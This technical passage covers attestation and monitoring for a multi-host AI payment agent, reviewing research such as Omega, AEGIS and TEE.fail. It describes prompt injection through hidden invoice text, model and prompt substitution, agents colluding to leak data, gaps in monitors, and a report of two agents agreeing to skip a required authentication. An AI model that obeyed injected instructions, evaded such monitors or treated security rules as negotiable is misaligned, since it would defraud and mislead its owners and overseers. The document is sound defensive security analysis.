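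The framework also places the software that evaluates the evidence inside the protected environment or next to it, and sends only signed results outside. This avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory every minute and keeps private data private. But if that software runs under the same kernel as the agent, an intruder who controls the kernel may be able to tamper with the evaluation. Spina and colleagues allow the software to run at a higher hardware privilege level than the agent's kernel, which is better for payments.

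When A restarts, the session ends. The verifier must discard its earlier trust in A and wait for a complete new attestation, even if A was down for only a few seconds.

### Whom each proof asks the bank to trust

A TPM quote, a confidential virtual machine's report and a cloud provider's instance document can all serve as evidence about a host, but the bank has to trust different parties for each one.

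| Kind of proof | Whom the bank has to trust | What the bank learns | What the bank could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote from a physical TPM | The makers of the TPM and the machine, and whoever has physical access | Which machine it is and what it measured as it loaded | Changes in memory after loading; an administrator who reads the agent's data |
| Report from a confidential virtual machine | The processor's maker, the GPU's maker if there is one, and any service that checks the report for the bank | That the hardware protection is genuine and which software it started with | Changes inside the virtual machine after launch; unknown flaws in the processor |
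| Instance identity document | The cloud provider | Which virtual machine the provider says this is | Altered software in that virtual machine; a dishonest or hacked provider |

A bank that uses a confidential virtual machine to avoid trusting its cloud provider may still have to trust the provider's checking service. In Microsoft's design, one Azure service validates the processor's report and another releases the key, so the bank is trusting Microsoft as well as AMD. To trust only AMD, the bank has to check the report itself against AMD's certificates. The same issue can arise with GPU evidence when the GPU's maker runs the service that checks it.

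Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that depends only on the chip maker's certificates from evidence that also passes through a service run by the cloud provider or the hardware vendor. They require each piece of evidence to be labeled with its type, but they do not rank the types.

For the invoice agent, a TPM is a sensible minimum on the company's own host A, where the company's administrators already have access. If the company rents host B, it has more reason to use a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU, since B's administrators work for someone else. An instance document can help identify a host on AWS, but it should not be the bank's only evidence that the host is running the right software.

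### Tests that must fail

A system that accepts the right machine may also accept the wrong one, so before relying on host A, the company and the bank should try to trick the verifier in four ways. Each attempt should change only one thing in a setup that passes, and the testers should check why the verifier refused it. If a request fails because its certificate has expired, for example, they still don't know whether the nonce check works.

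To test whether the verifier rejects a replayed quote, the tester records a valid quote from A, requests a new challenge and sends the old quote in reply. The signature will still be correct, but the verifier must refuse the quote because the nonce is wrong. The tester then answers another new challenge correctly, but after the permitted time. The verifier should refuse that answer too, because the evidence is stale.

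To test whether the verifier detects an altered program, a tester can change one line of the control program and restart it. The log should then contain a new measurement that matches no reference value. If the tester edits the log to show the approved measurement instead, the value the verifier calculates from the log should no longer match the signed register.

The test must alter the file that contains the agent's logic. Many control programs are written in Python, and Spina and colleagues warn that IMA works best on compiled programs and may miss scripts that load while a program is running. The verifier could then measure the approved Python interpreter but miss the changed script. If the check still passes after the script is changed, the company needs to measure the scripts as well, for example by packaging them in a container image and checking the image's hash. Model files and instructions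 raise further problems.

To test whether a copied key works on another host, the tester copies the certificate and key files from host A to host E and tries to log in as A. With SPIRL's method, only A's TPM can decrypt the private key file, so E should not be able to sign. If the tester pairs A's certificate with a key from E's own TPM, the server should report that the public keys do not match. A software TPM emulator should also fail, unless someone left its fingerprint or certificate authority on the approved list after an earlier trial.

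Another useful test is to switch off the attestation service and restart the agent. Some software would fall back to an ordinary local key to keep working, which would let the copied-key attack succeed. Microsoft's design instead requires the agent to stop whenever the policy requires attestation.

To test the identity check, the company can run a different program on A, the control program's host, under another user account and have it request the control program's identity from the local SPIRE process. The request should fail. The company can then run the same test under the control program's own account. If the request now succeeds, the company registered only the user ID and should add a hash of the program or its image.

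A second copy of the genuine control program running under the same account is harder to distinguish. It matches every registered fact, so SPIRE will normally give both copies the same identity. If the credential is supposed to identify one instance, the company should run each copy under a separate user account, register a separate identity for each, and repeat the test to confirm that neither copy can obtain the other's credential.

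## Proving the agent's model, instructions and conduct

Host A can pass every test described so far and still run the wrong agent. Its model, instructions or tools may have changed even though its hardware is genuine, its kernel is unmodified and its control program is approved. These changes don't alter the control program's hash, because the program reads the model, instructions and tools from other files or machines. *Who Governs the Machine?* warns that an agent can present a valid identifier and a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model.

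*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports a simulation in which ordinary identity checks missed changes to an agent's model and instructions. In one attack, the attacker replaced the agent's approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo but left its key and certificate alone. Checks on the key and certificate never stopped the substitute in 75 trials, but the system stopped it every time when it also compared the running model with the approved one. The swap wasn't visible in the agent's work, because the new model did the job. In another attack, the attacker rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Without a check on the prompt, the attack failed only 27 per cent of the time, when the model refused the new instructions. Comparing the prompt's hash with the approved one stopped the attack every time.

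These comparisons ran in the same process as the simulated agent. They show what a verifier can detect from a correct measurement, but a real verifier has to get that measurement from a remote host. In the software released with the simulation, the agent's own host reports what it is running, and a compromised host can send a false report. The machine therefore has to measure the code that hashes the model and the prompt at startup, so that the hardware evidence covers that code.

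### Which parts to hash

An agent has more parts than a model and a prompt, and some of them change much faster than others.

| Part | How often it changes | Is a hash useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | When the owner updates or replaces the model | Yes, if the verifier can get evidence from the machine that runs the model |
| Adapters | Whenever the company retrains them | Yes, but each needs its own hash |
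| Fixed instructions | Perhaps weekly, as staff correct mistakes | Yes |
| Tool list and tool code | With each software release, or during a session if the agent can load tools | Yes for local code; for a remote tool, the hash covers only its description |
| Spending rules | Rarely | Yes |
| Memory | After every payment | Not as a fixed approved value, though hashes can reveal altered entries |
| Invoices and payment orders | With every request | Not for approval, though a hash can tie one order to one piece of evidence |

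An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular kind of work. It loads separately from the base model, so the base model's hash will still match if someone replaces the adapter with a malicious one.

Tools need similar care. The ATI simulation identifies a tool by its module and function name, so an intruder who edited the function but kept its name might go undetected. A hash of the code would reveal the edit. *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests fixing the whole tool list when the agent starts, which would let one measurement cover every tool the agent can use in that session. The proposal is speculative, and it would stop the agent from adding a tool partway through a job, which is a good restriction for an agent that pays invoices. But fixing the list doesn't show that the approved tools are safe together. A tool that reads supplier records and a tool that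 sends email may each be harmless, but an agent with both can leak the records.

If the company buys access to a model through another firm's API, host A can prove which service it called but can't hash the model's weights. The bank then has to trust the model's provider or find a way to check the outputs without trusting the provider's machines.

A hash of the model also doesn't let a verifier confirm the agent's decision by running the model again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give a different answer to the same invoice. Sokolov explains that an exact repeat would require the same sampling settings, random number generator state and numerical set-up. The numerical set-up matters because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The evidence can still tie a payment order to a machine in a known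 state.

### Omega

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a system that measures almost everything in the table. The obvious design would give each agent its own confidential virtual machine, but these took about 18 seconds to start in their tests, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 on one server. Omega instead puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate them:

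- At the most privileged level, a small monitor controls access to memory and keeps a virtual TPM.
- At the middle level, the platform software manages storage and the GPU. An orchestrator starts the agents, passes on their messages and checks their actions against a policy.
- At the least privileged level, each agent runs in its own sandbox, and so does the model. An agent has no network connection of its own and must send every request through the orchestrator.

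Attestation has three phases.

1. **Platform initialisation.** The processor measures the monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform's kernel. Their measurements go into the virtual TPM, and start-up continues only if they match the values stored in the monitor. The platform then checks the GPU's own evidence and opens an encrypted channel to it.
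2. **Platform attestation.** A user sends a nonce. The platform creates a new key pair and gets a signed report from the processor. The report contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of the new public key. The user checks these and the virtual TPM's measurements, then agrees on an encryption key with the platform. Each user does this once.
3. **Agent execution.** The user sends a task, a policy and another nonce. The first time an agent runs, the platform fetches its code, model, adapters and built-in policy from a registry, hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory. When the agent finishes, the platform hashes the input, the user's policy and the result.

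The user then receives the result with a final report, which contains:

stored hashes of (code, model, adapters, agent's policy) + new hashes of (input, user's policy, result) + nonce

Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because each new report needs fresh hashes only for the new parts. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. Repeating all of this for *n* tasks would take 25.7*n* seconds, but attesting the platform, model and agent only once reduces that to 25.5 + 0.2*n* seconds. For 100 invoices, the total is about 46 seconds instead of 43 minutes.

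Like a TPM's measurements, the stored hashes do not reflect later changes in memory. Omega's design assumes that a part keeps behaving as measured once it has passed, so it depends heavily on the barriers between the agents, the model and the platform. Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype that lacked the privilege levels meant to provide those barriers, as well as the measured start-up of the first phase. They estimate from a separate benchmark that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time, but this does not show whether the separation would hold against an attacker.

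Omega's protocol was checked with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. The model allowed an attacker to read, change and drop every network message. Tamarin confirmed that if a user accepts a final report, a genuine Omega system produced the result with the configuration the user requested. This proof covers the design of the messages, not the code. It also assumes that the hardware's reports are sound and that the link to the registry is secure. Omega does not defend against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing.

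The slowdown is moderate. Each step of an agent's work took about 7 per cent longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than with containers, but 5 to 20 per cent less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. These comparisons exclude the time for measurement.

To use Omega, the company would have to put its control program and model in the same virtual machine, for example by moving the control program from A to B. One report would then cover both. If the memory stayed on C and the tool worker on D, the report would include what they sent but not the state of C or D.

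### Measuring everything or a small core

Full measurement makes any unexpected change visible, but it also requires someone to approve every expected change. If the company corrects the agent's instructions weekly and updates its tools monthly, the verifier will need new reference values more than 60 times a year, and whoever approves them may soon stop reading them. The benefit to the bank is also limited if the instructions are private, because the bank can learn from their hash only whether they have changed.

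The alternative is to measure only a small core that rarely changes, and use it to handle keys and rules. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put a public safety filter and a wrapper program in a TEE, which measures both. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and isn't measured, but all its inputs and outputs must pass through the wrapper. Users get a signed statement that ties the response to the measured filter. Verification caught every attempt to change the filter's code, the statement or the response.

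On Amazon's hardware, the filter and the agent took 25 to 38 per cent longer than they did outside the TEE, and producing the statement took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would have been enough without the TEE, but at 19 cents an hour, the cost hardly matters for an agent that moves money.

Jin and colleagues stress that a proof of this kind does not prove safety. One of the filters they tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, so a user could receive a valid proof that a filter had run even though it missed the problem. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting around it. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the protected environment, it may be able to bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to add only text, not executable code.

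A core for payments can be much simpler than a filter that has to recognise unsafe language. The company could write a short program that holds the only key the bank accepts. It would sign an order only if:

- the amount plus the day's earlier payments is no more than the limit *L*
- the account is on an approved list
- the invoice has not already been paid

The core should keep the approved list and the payment history itself, out of reach of an intruder on C.

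The agent must have no other way to pay. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes this a formal condition: the record of actions can be complete if the component that carries them out is the only one that holds the credentials for them. An agent with a spare API key could make a payment that the core did not record.

The core also has to be ordinary code outside the model. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were told to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed that only one of them would prove its identity. A model can treat a rule in its prompt as negotiable, so the decision to release a key should never depend on the model's agreement.

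For the invoice agent, the small core is the better basis for the bank's trust, because the bank can review its few hundred lines of code once and expect the hash to stay the same for months. The company should still hash the model, adapters, instructions and tools, since a changed prompt is often an early sign of a break-in. The payment key must stay locked if the core's hash is wrong, but if only the instructions have changed, the agent could keep preparing payments for a person to approve until somebody explains the change.

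### An approved agent that does the wrong thing

All these hashes can match while the agent does something its owner never authorised. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains an instruction in white text to send the company's bank details to an outside address. The invoice is new data, so it has no reference value, and the model, instructions and tools are all as approved.

The ATI simulation stopped 52 per cent of prompt injections both before and after checks on the model, tools and prompt were added. The rate depended on the model used. Two of the five models stopped none of the attacks, and another stopped 93 per cent. *Who Governs the Machine?* explains why. When a program follows a fixed path, evidence of its code is nearly as good as evidence of its behaviour. But an agent works out its steps as it goes, so the same measured components can produce very different behaviour.

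A policy outside the model can block some of this. Bodea and colleagues tried five kinds of injected instruction against an agent that used an open model, GPT OSS 120B. Without a policy, 98 per cent of the attacks led to a harmful tool call. With Omega's policies, none did, and each check took about 40 milliseconds. But they wrote a policy to suit each attack, so the result shows only that the policies work when their author has foreseen the attack.

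One of the attacks resembled invoice fraud. The user asked for a transfer of 125 dollars, and hidden text contained an instruction to add 1,000 to the amount. Omega's policy required the agent to ask the user before any transfer, so the defence worked only if the user noticed the wrong figure. Even when an attack was blocked, the agent didn't always complete the user's task. It made the correct tool call 99 per cent of the time in normal use, 71 per cent with injected text, and 81 per cent with injected text and a policy.

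### AEGIS and the attestation of conduct

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, extend attestation from the agent's parts to its actions. Their system, AEGIS, is for the shared computing clusters that scientists use, where an agent runs with all of its user's permissions. They worry most about what they call a hijacked authorised agent, which has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. AEGIS works as follows:

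1. Before a job starts, it gets a profile of what it may do. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, the amount of data, running time and contact with other agents. The user can write it or start from a template, or a language model can draft it from the description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
2. On each machine, a monitor inside the Linux kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, makes a connection, sends data or starts a program.
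3. Every second, the monitor signs a summary of these actions and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes a file that another reads soon afterwards, since the two could be passing data in secret.
5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

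On host D, the profile might allow the agent to open the invoice folder, run the text extractor and connect to A. If white text on an invoice led the agent to open a key file or contact an unknown server, the verifier would detect an action outside the profile even though every hash still matched.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one 256-core server with four attacks. In two, the hostile instructions came from a shared data file or a shared temporary folder. A third used a compromised tool, and in the fourth several agents worked together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, each time in the first summary after the attack began.

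The median detection delay was about half a second, because the attacks started halfway through the one-second interval between summaries. With summaries every 10 seconds, the delay rose to 5 seconds. Between 50 and 519 bytes of data leaked before detection, and even the smallest leak was large enough to hold a 32-byte private key.

The verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of the processor's time. The monitor added 24 per cent to the time taken by tests that only opened files, and 28 per cent to tests that only read them. It would normally slow real work much less. In a simulation with 500 agents, the total overhead was about 4 per cent.

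Li and colleagues also replayed four recorded attacks against other defences. A network filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a system that looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but switching off any one of its four specialised checks let one attack through. The result therefore shows mainly that each check can catch the attack it was built for, and a new kind of attack might get past all of them.

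The test for false alarms was also small. AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. Even if those actions were independent and typical, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that takes hundreds of actions a day could not work with that rate, so the company would need a much longer trial.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS will not catch anything the profile should forbid but does not, so they want a person to review each profile where the stakes are high. They also assume that the kernel, the monitor and the scheduler can be trusted, so AEGIS still needs the evidence about the host described earlier. They acknowledge too that their central verifier may not cope with thousands of machines.

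For payments, the greater problem is that AEGIS acts after the event. Half a second is a good response time for a slow leak of research data, but a single payment order can do all its damage in less time. AEGIS also monitors only files, connections and byte counts, so it can't distinguish an encrypted order to pay a thief from one to pay a supplier. The company should therefore use such monitoring to detect an agent acting outside its job, and rely on the core to check each payment before signing it.

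### An acceptance table for one machine

The company and the bank can now decide which checks a single machine must pass before they rely on it. Sokolov's terms are more informative than a plain "fail". Evidence is "attested" if it is fresh and matches the reference values, "contested" if the signature is valid but the measurements are wrong, and "expired" if it is too old. A contested result needs investigation, but an expired one may need only a new request. Sokolov records separately whether the action was authorised. An authorised action from a contested machine needs urgent attention because the machine is not what its owner claimed, even though the authorisation looks right.

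The table is for a machine that runs the whole agent. If a machine holds only some parts, testers can leave out the rows that do not apply.

| Property | Test | Required result | What still rests on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine machine with approved start-up software | Replay an old quote; alter the start-up software; copy the key files to another machine | Expired; contested; no valid signature from the copy | The makers' keys and the first measuring code are sound, and nobody has moved the chip |
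| Right process | Have another program ask for the agent's credential | Refusal | The kernel identifies the caller correctly |
| Payment core | Change one line of its code and restart it | Contested, and the payment key stays locked | The approved code has no serious flaw |
| Model and adapters | Swap the model file; restore it and swap only an adapter | Contested both times, before the agent handles an invoice | Nothing changes in memory after hashing |
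| Instructions | Change one word of the fixed prompt | Contested, and payments wait for a person's approval | The approved prompt is sensible |
| Tools | Edit a tool without renaming it; try to add one during a session | Contested; refusal to load the new tool | The approved tools are safe in combination, and remote tools match their descriptions |
| Memory | Alter one stored account number | The agent refuses the record | The record was true when someone wrote it, and the store is the latest version |
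| Link between evidence and order | Attach valid evidence to a different payment order | Rejection of the order | The original order was correct |
| Spending rules | Submit invoices with hidden text that asks for a new account or an amount over the limit | The core refuses to sign | The limit and the account list are right; a forged invoice that satisfies both can still pass |
| Conduct | Make the agent open a forbidden file and contact an unlisted server | An alert in the next summary, after which the job stops and its credentials end | The profile covers everything important, and the kernel and monitor are honest |
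| Ordinary work | Run several months of past invoices without sending the payments | No unexplained refusals or alerts | Future invoices resemble past ones |

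## Why proofs from separate machines do not prove one agent

Suppose the invoice agent's four hosts all pass the tests that apply to them. The bank's verifier then has four pieces of fresh evidence, each with a valid signature from a key it trusts. The bank still can't conclude that these four hosts worked together on the payment order it just received. If the agent ran on a single machine, the bank could have more or less assumed that, for four reasons that don't hold across separate machines.

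A single machine can have one root of trust, such as its TPM, but the four hosts have several. A, C and D might have TPMs from one maker, while the rented server B has an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The bank has to trust all of these makers, and a flaw in one maker's product exposes whatever any host that uses it contributes to the payment.

Programs on one machine also exchange data through memory that a measured kernel controls, but data between A and B crosses networks, gateways and load balancers that nobody has measured. Encryption protects this data only if A knows that the key it is using belongs to B.

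Four hosts produce four quotes at four different times, whereas one quote can describe a whole machine at a single moment. A single machine also usually has one administrator, who can say what changed and when. B's administrators, however, work for another firm and may replace its kernel without telling the company or the bank.

### Evidence from the wrong agent

The company keeps a test copy of the agent to try out new instructions. The copy's memory store, on host T, runs the same software as C but holds practice records that many more people can edit. An intruder adds an account number to T under a real supplier's name, then changes a network setting so that A looks up suppliers on T instead of C.

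The verifier requests evidence from the hosts that contributed to the order. T's hardware is genuine, its software matches the reference values and its quote contains the right nonce, so T passes along with A, B and D. The bank now has four valid proofs and an order to pay the intruder. This is evidence splicing, in which a verifier accepts valid evidence from hosts that serve different agents as evidence of one agent. A payment core with its own list of approved accounts would refuse the order, but the protection would then come entirely from that list, not from the evidence about the memory store.

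Sending the same nonce to all four hosts doesn't help, because T can sign it just as C can. Either the verifier must know beforehand which host keys belong to this instance of the agent, or the signed data must include an instance identifier that an intruder on T cannot choose.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated splicing on real hardware against applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in confidential virtual machines. The researchers forged the processor's evidence and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. One application, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while its workload ran without any hardware protection.

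Sakurai (2026) warns in *TEE Anchor* of a similar trick with ownership certificates. An organisation publishes certificates for the machines it manages. An attacker copies one and presents it with a valid attestation report from a machine in the attacker's home. A verifier that checks the two documents separately will accept both.

### A genuine machine that answers for another

In a relay attack, a compromised machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a healthy machine and returns the healthy machine's answer as its own. Parno called this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008).

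In Parno's example, a user named Alice wants to check her computer before typing in a secret. Malware on the computer sends her challenge to the attacker's machine. The TPM in that machine answers correctly and has a valid certificate from its maker. The certificate proves only that the key belongs to some TPM, so Alice can't tell that the answer came from another machine. She trusts her computer, and the malware reads her secret.

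Parno set out the reasoning in formal logic to find where it goes wrong. Alice knows that nobody has physically tampered with her computer, so she can trust any TPM inside it, and through that TPM the computer's software. The faulty step is a rule that Alice has to adopt because she has no other information:

computer *c* reports that TPM *t* is inside it → TPM *t* is inside *c*

The malware makes a false report, and the rules then imply both that Alice's computer is trustworthy and that it isn't.

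Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker who owns the second machine can extract its TPM's private key and give it to the malware in advance. Timing the reply doesn't work either, because TPMs of the period took half a second or more to sign, and in that time a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times. The rule has to change so that Alice believes a TPM is in the computer only if a person she trusts has confirmed it or she has a direct hardware connection to the chip.

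This is easy enough for the company's own servers. A technician installs host A and records its TPM's public key, and the verifier accepts only that key for A. It is harder for rented machines, because the cloud provider may move the model to a different server every day.

Even with the right key on record, the verifier has to know that the machine that signed the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection. Most connections between hosts use TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. During the opening handshake, the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, and researchers have found serious faults in how several designs do this.

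*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses designs that send evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not which server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any protected server that runs the same software. If A connects to B this way, it might send the company's invoices to a stranger's copy of the same model server. One compromised TEE anywhere would put every such connection at risk.

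Restoring the certificate does not prevent relay attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. Some designs put the client's nonce in the evidence, others the server's public key, and others a value from early in the handshake. Using ProVerif, a tool for analysing security protocols, they found that none of the seven ties the evidence to the key that later encrypts the data. A client can therefore accept evidence from one machine while talking to another. The attacker needs a temporary private key from the protected software, but that key might leak or come from a faulty random number generator.

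This work is still an Internet-Draft, but a conference has accepted the underlying paper after peer review, and several vendors have confirmed the flaw. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. One IETF proposal was withdrawn in July 2026, and the software firm Privasys changed its design in September. The draft recommends attesting after the handshake, when the evidence can include a value that depends on the connection's shared secret.

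Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines claiming that confidential computing itself is broken. Anjuna has a commercial interest because it sells confidential-computing software, but it is right that the fault lies in how these protocols use attestation, not in the hardware. A builder can fix the fault by changing the protocol. Until then, A and B are still using the faulty protocol.

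Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, work out what an attacker needs to sit between a client and a genuine protected service. The attacker reads each request, forwards it to the service and returns the real answer, so nothing looks wrong. There are at least two ways to do this:

- Steal the service's TLS credential and get access to any live protected machine that the client's policy accepts.
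- Steal the TLS credential and copy the private key that the evidence endorses. The attacker can then use an ordinary computer.

Some designs use one long-lived key as both the TLS credential and the key in the evidence. An attacker then needs to steal only that key. The company should use separate keys, particularly because TLS credentials are often stored on gateways outside the protected machine.

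TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, attests that the server's one-time contribution to the connection's encryption keys came from inside its confidential virtual machine. It holds back the client's data until the check passes and requires no application changes. In their tests, small requests took 57 to 66 per cent less time than with a nested encrypted tunnel. An attacker with a stolen credential and an acceptable protected machine can still succeed, so the client also needs to restrict which machines it accepts.

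*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays by testing whether two protected programs share a machine. Two such programs on the same machine can derive the same secret key, so one encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. If the evidence came from another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. This test cannot show that A and B belong together, because they are supposed to be on different machines.

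The bank is connected only to A, so even if A passes on valid evidence from B, the bank doesn't know that the payment A proposes came from B. A has to check B's evidence against the A–B connection and report the result, and the bank has to trust A's approved code to do both.

### Checks at different times

The verifier checks A at second 0, and A passes. An intruder takes over A at second 20. D has been running an altered invoice reader since the morning, but the company reinstalls D's software at second 40, and D passes its check at second 45.

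If the bank accepts evidence up to 60 seconds old, then at second 50 it has acceptable evidence for both hosts. But A was sound only until second 20 and D only from second 40, so they were never sound at the same time.

Suppose each host *i* passes its check at time *tᵢ* and then stays sound for at least *d* seconds. All the hosts were certainly sound together at the time of the last check if:

max *tᵢ* − min *tᵢ* < *d*

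Here the checks were 45 seconds apart and A lasted only 20 seconds, so the condition fails. The bank's 60-second limit on the age of evidence doesn't change this. The bank doesn't know *d*, which depends on when an intruder arrives, and narrowing the gap between checks reduces the risk but can't eliminate it.

A second round of checks gives more assurance. Suppose the verifier checks A at second 0 and D at second 45, then A again at second 50 and D at second 95. A TPM's registers reflect every measurement since the machine started, and a TPM 2.0 quote includes a count of restarts. If A's second quote shows the same count and only approved measurements, A loaded nothing unapproved between seconds 0 and 50. If D's quotes show the same for seconds 45 to 95, then neither machine loaded anything unapproved during the five seconds when the two periods overlap.

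To cover a payment, the overlap has to include all the work on it. So the first round must finish before D opens the invoice, and the second must start after A has prepared the order. The bank can hold the payment until the second round passes, a trivial delay for most invoices. This method still misses attacks that change only memory.

### Adding up the risk

Every extra host is another thing that can go wrong. If each host is sound with probability *p*, and the hosts fail independently, then all *n* are sound with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99:

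- four hosts: 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961
- 100 hosts: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

The 0.99 is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure for how often a host that passes attestation is compromised. Whatever the true figure is, for a 99 per cent chance that all 100 hosts are sound, each one needs a probability of about 0.9999 of being sound.

It is unsafe to assume that attacks on the four hosts succeed or fail independently. The hosts may run the same kernel, so one kernel flaw could expose all of them. One administrator may be able to log in to A, C and D, so anyone who steals that administrator's password would gain access to all three.

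Suppose each host still has a 1 per cent chance of compromise, but half of that risk comes from one administrator's account that controls all four. The chance that all four are sound is 0.995 × (0.99 ÷ 0.995)⁴, or about 0.975. That is slightly better than the 0.961 for independent hosts, because the failures tend to happen together. But the chance that all four are compromised rises from 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, to about one in 200.

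When hosts share an administrator, an intruder who controls one may well control the rest. This weakens any design in which the hosts check one another. For example, the company might require C and D to confirm what A is doing because it assumes an intruder is unlikely to control all of them.

Shared keys can have the same effect. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines each hold a copy of the same master key in an Intel SGX enclave. They extracted a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. Adding machines to such a network makes it less secure, because each one is another place to steal the key from.

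### The physical attacks of 2025

The Secret attack was one result of three research projects in 2025 that broke TEEs with cheap equipment. In each, the researchers had physical access to a server and fitted a device between its processor and memory.

| Attack | Protection it affects | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestation evidence | Under $1,000 |
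| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | The ability to read and alter SGX's protected memory; a breach of confidentiality and integrity on SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics. It extracted a key in under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail extended the work to newer servers and took its Intel keys from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Earlier researchers had estimated that this kind of equipment cost around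 $170,000. It now costs under $1,000, which puts the attack within reach of hobbyists.

Battering RAM also shows that a check can become out of date after a machine passes it. According to the attack's website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally while the server starts and passes every trust check, and the attacker switches it on later. Repeating the startup checks more often would not reveal it. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says that people with the necessary access might include data-centre maintenance staff and governments.

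The makers do not dispute the results, but they regard physical attacks as outside the protection they promise. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE in response to WireTap and Battering RAM, and it kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It does offer an integrity feature on some newer processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD planned no mitigations for either attack that affected its products, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

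These replies are consistent with what the makers had published before. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the design protects against the company that runs the cloud software but relies on the company that houses the hardware not to attack it physically. One company usually does both, so the customer has to trust the same company the design is meant to protect against. A confidential virtual machine on B therefore protects the invoice agent from an administrator who logs in remotely, but much less from a technician who can open the server.

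Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare the 7.5 severity score of the flaw they report with TEE.fail's lack of a score, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison is unfair because TEE.fail has no score only because the makers treat it as out of scope, so the missing score doesn't indicate how much damage it can do.

Attackers don't always need physical access, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind AMD's attestation key from the EPYC Milan generation of its server processors.

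### Hosts that do not exist

A stolen attestation key does far more damage than the loss of one server. The verifier checks only a signature over some measurements and a nonce, and it accepts them because only genuine hardware should hold the key. Someone who has copied the key can sign any measurements, with whatever nonce the verifier sends.

The thief could therefore invent hosts A, B, C and D on an ordinary laptop. Each would appear to be protected hardware running approved software and would answer new challenges correctly. The thief could read any data encrypted to one of these hosts. Chuang and colleagues confirm that they could use an extracted Intel key to sign forged evidence on any processor. More frequent checks would not help, because the thief could answer them all.

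However, the maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from, so all the hosts that the thief forges with one key have the same chip identity. Several confidential virtual machines can legitimately share a server, so a shared identity doesn't prove fraud, but it should raise suspicion if the four hosts are meant to be in different data centres. The verifier can also reject any chip that isn't on an approved list.

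Sakurai's TEE Anchor turns such a list into certificates. The organisation signs the chip identity of each machine it manages, and the verifier compares the signed identity with the one in the attestation evidence. The verifier then rejects a key stolen from somebody else's machine, as well as the copied certificate from the earlier splicing attack. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, and the organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

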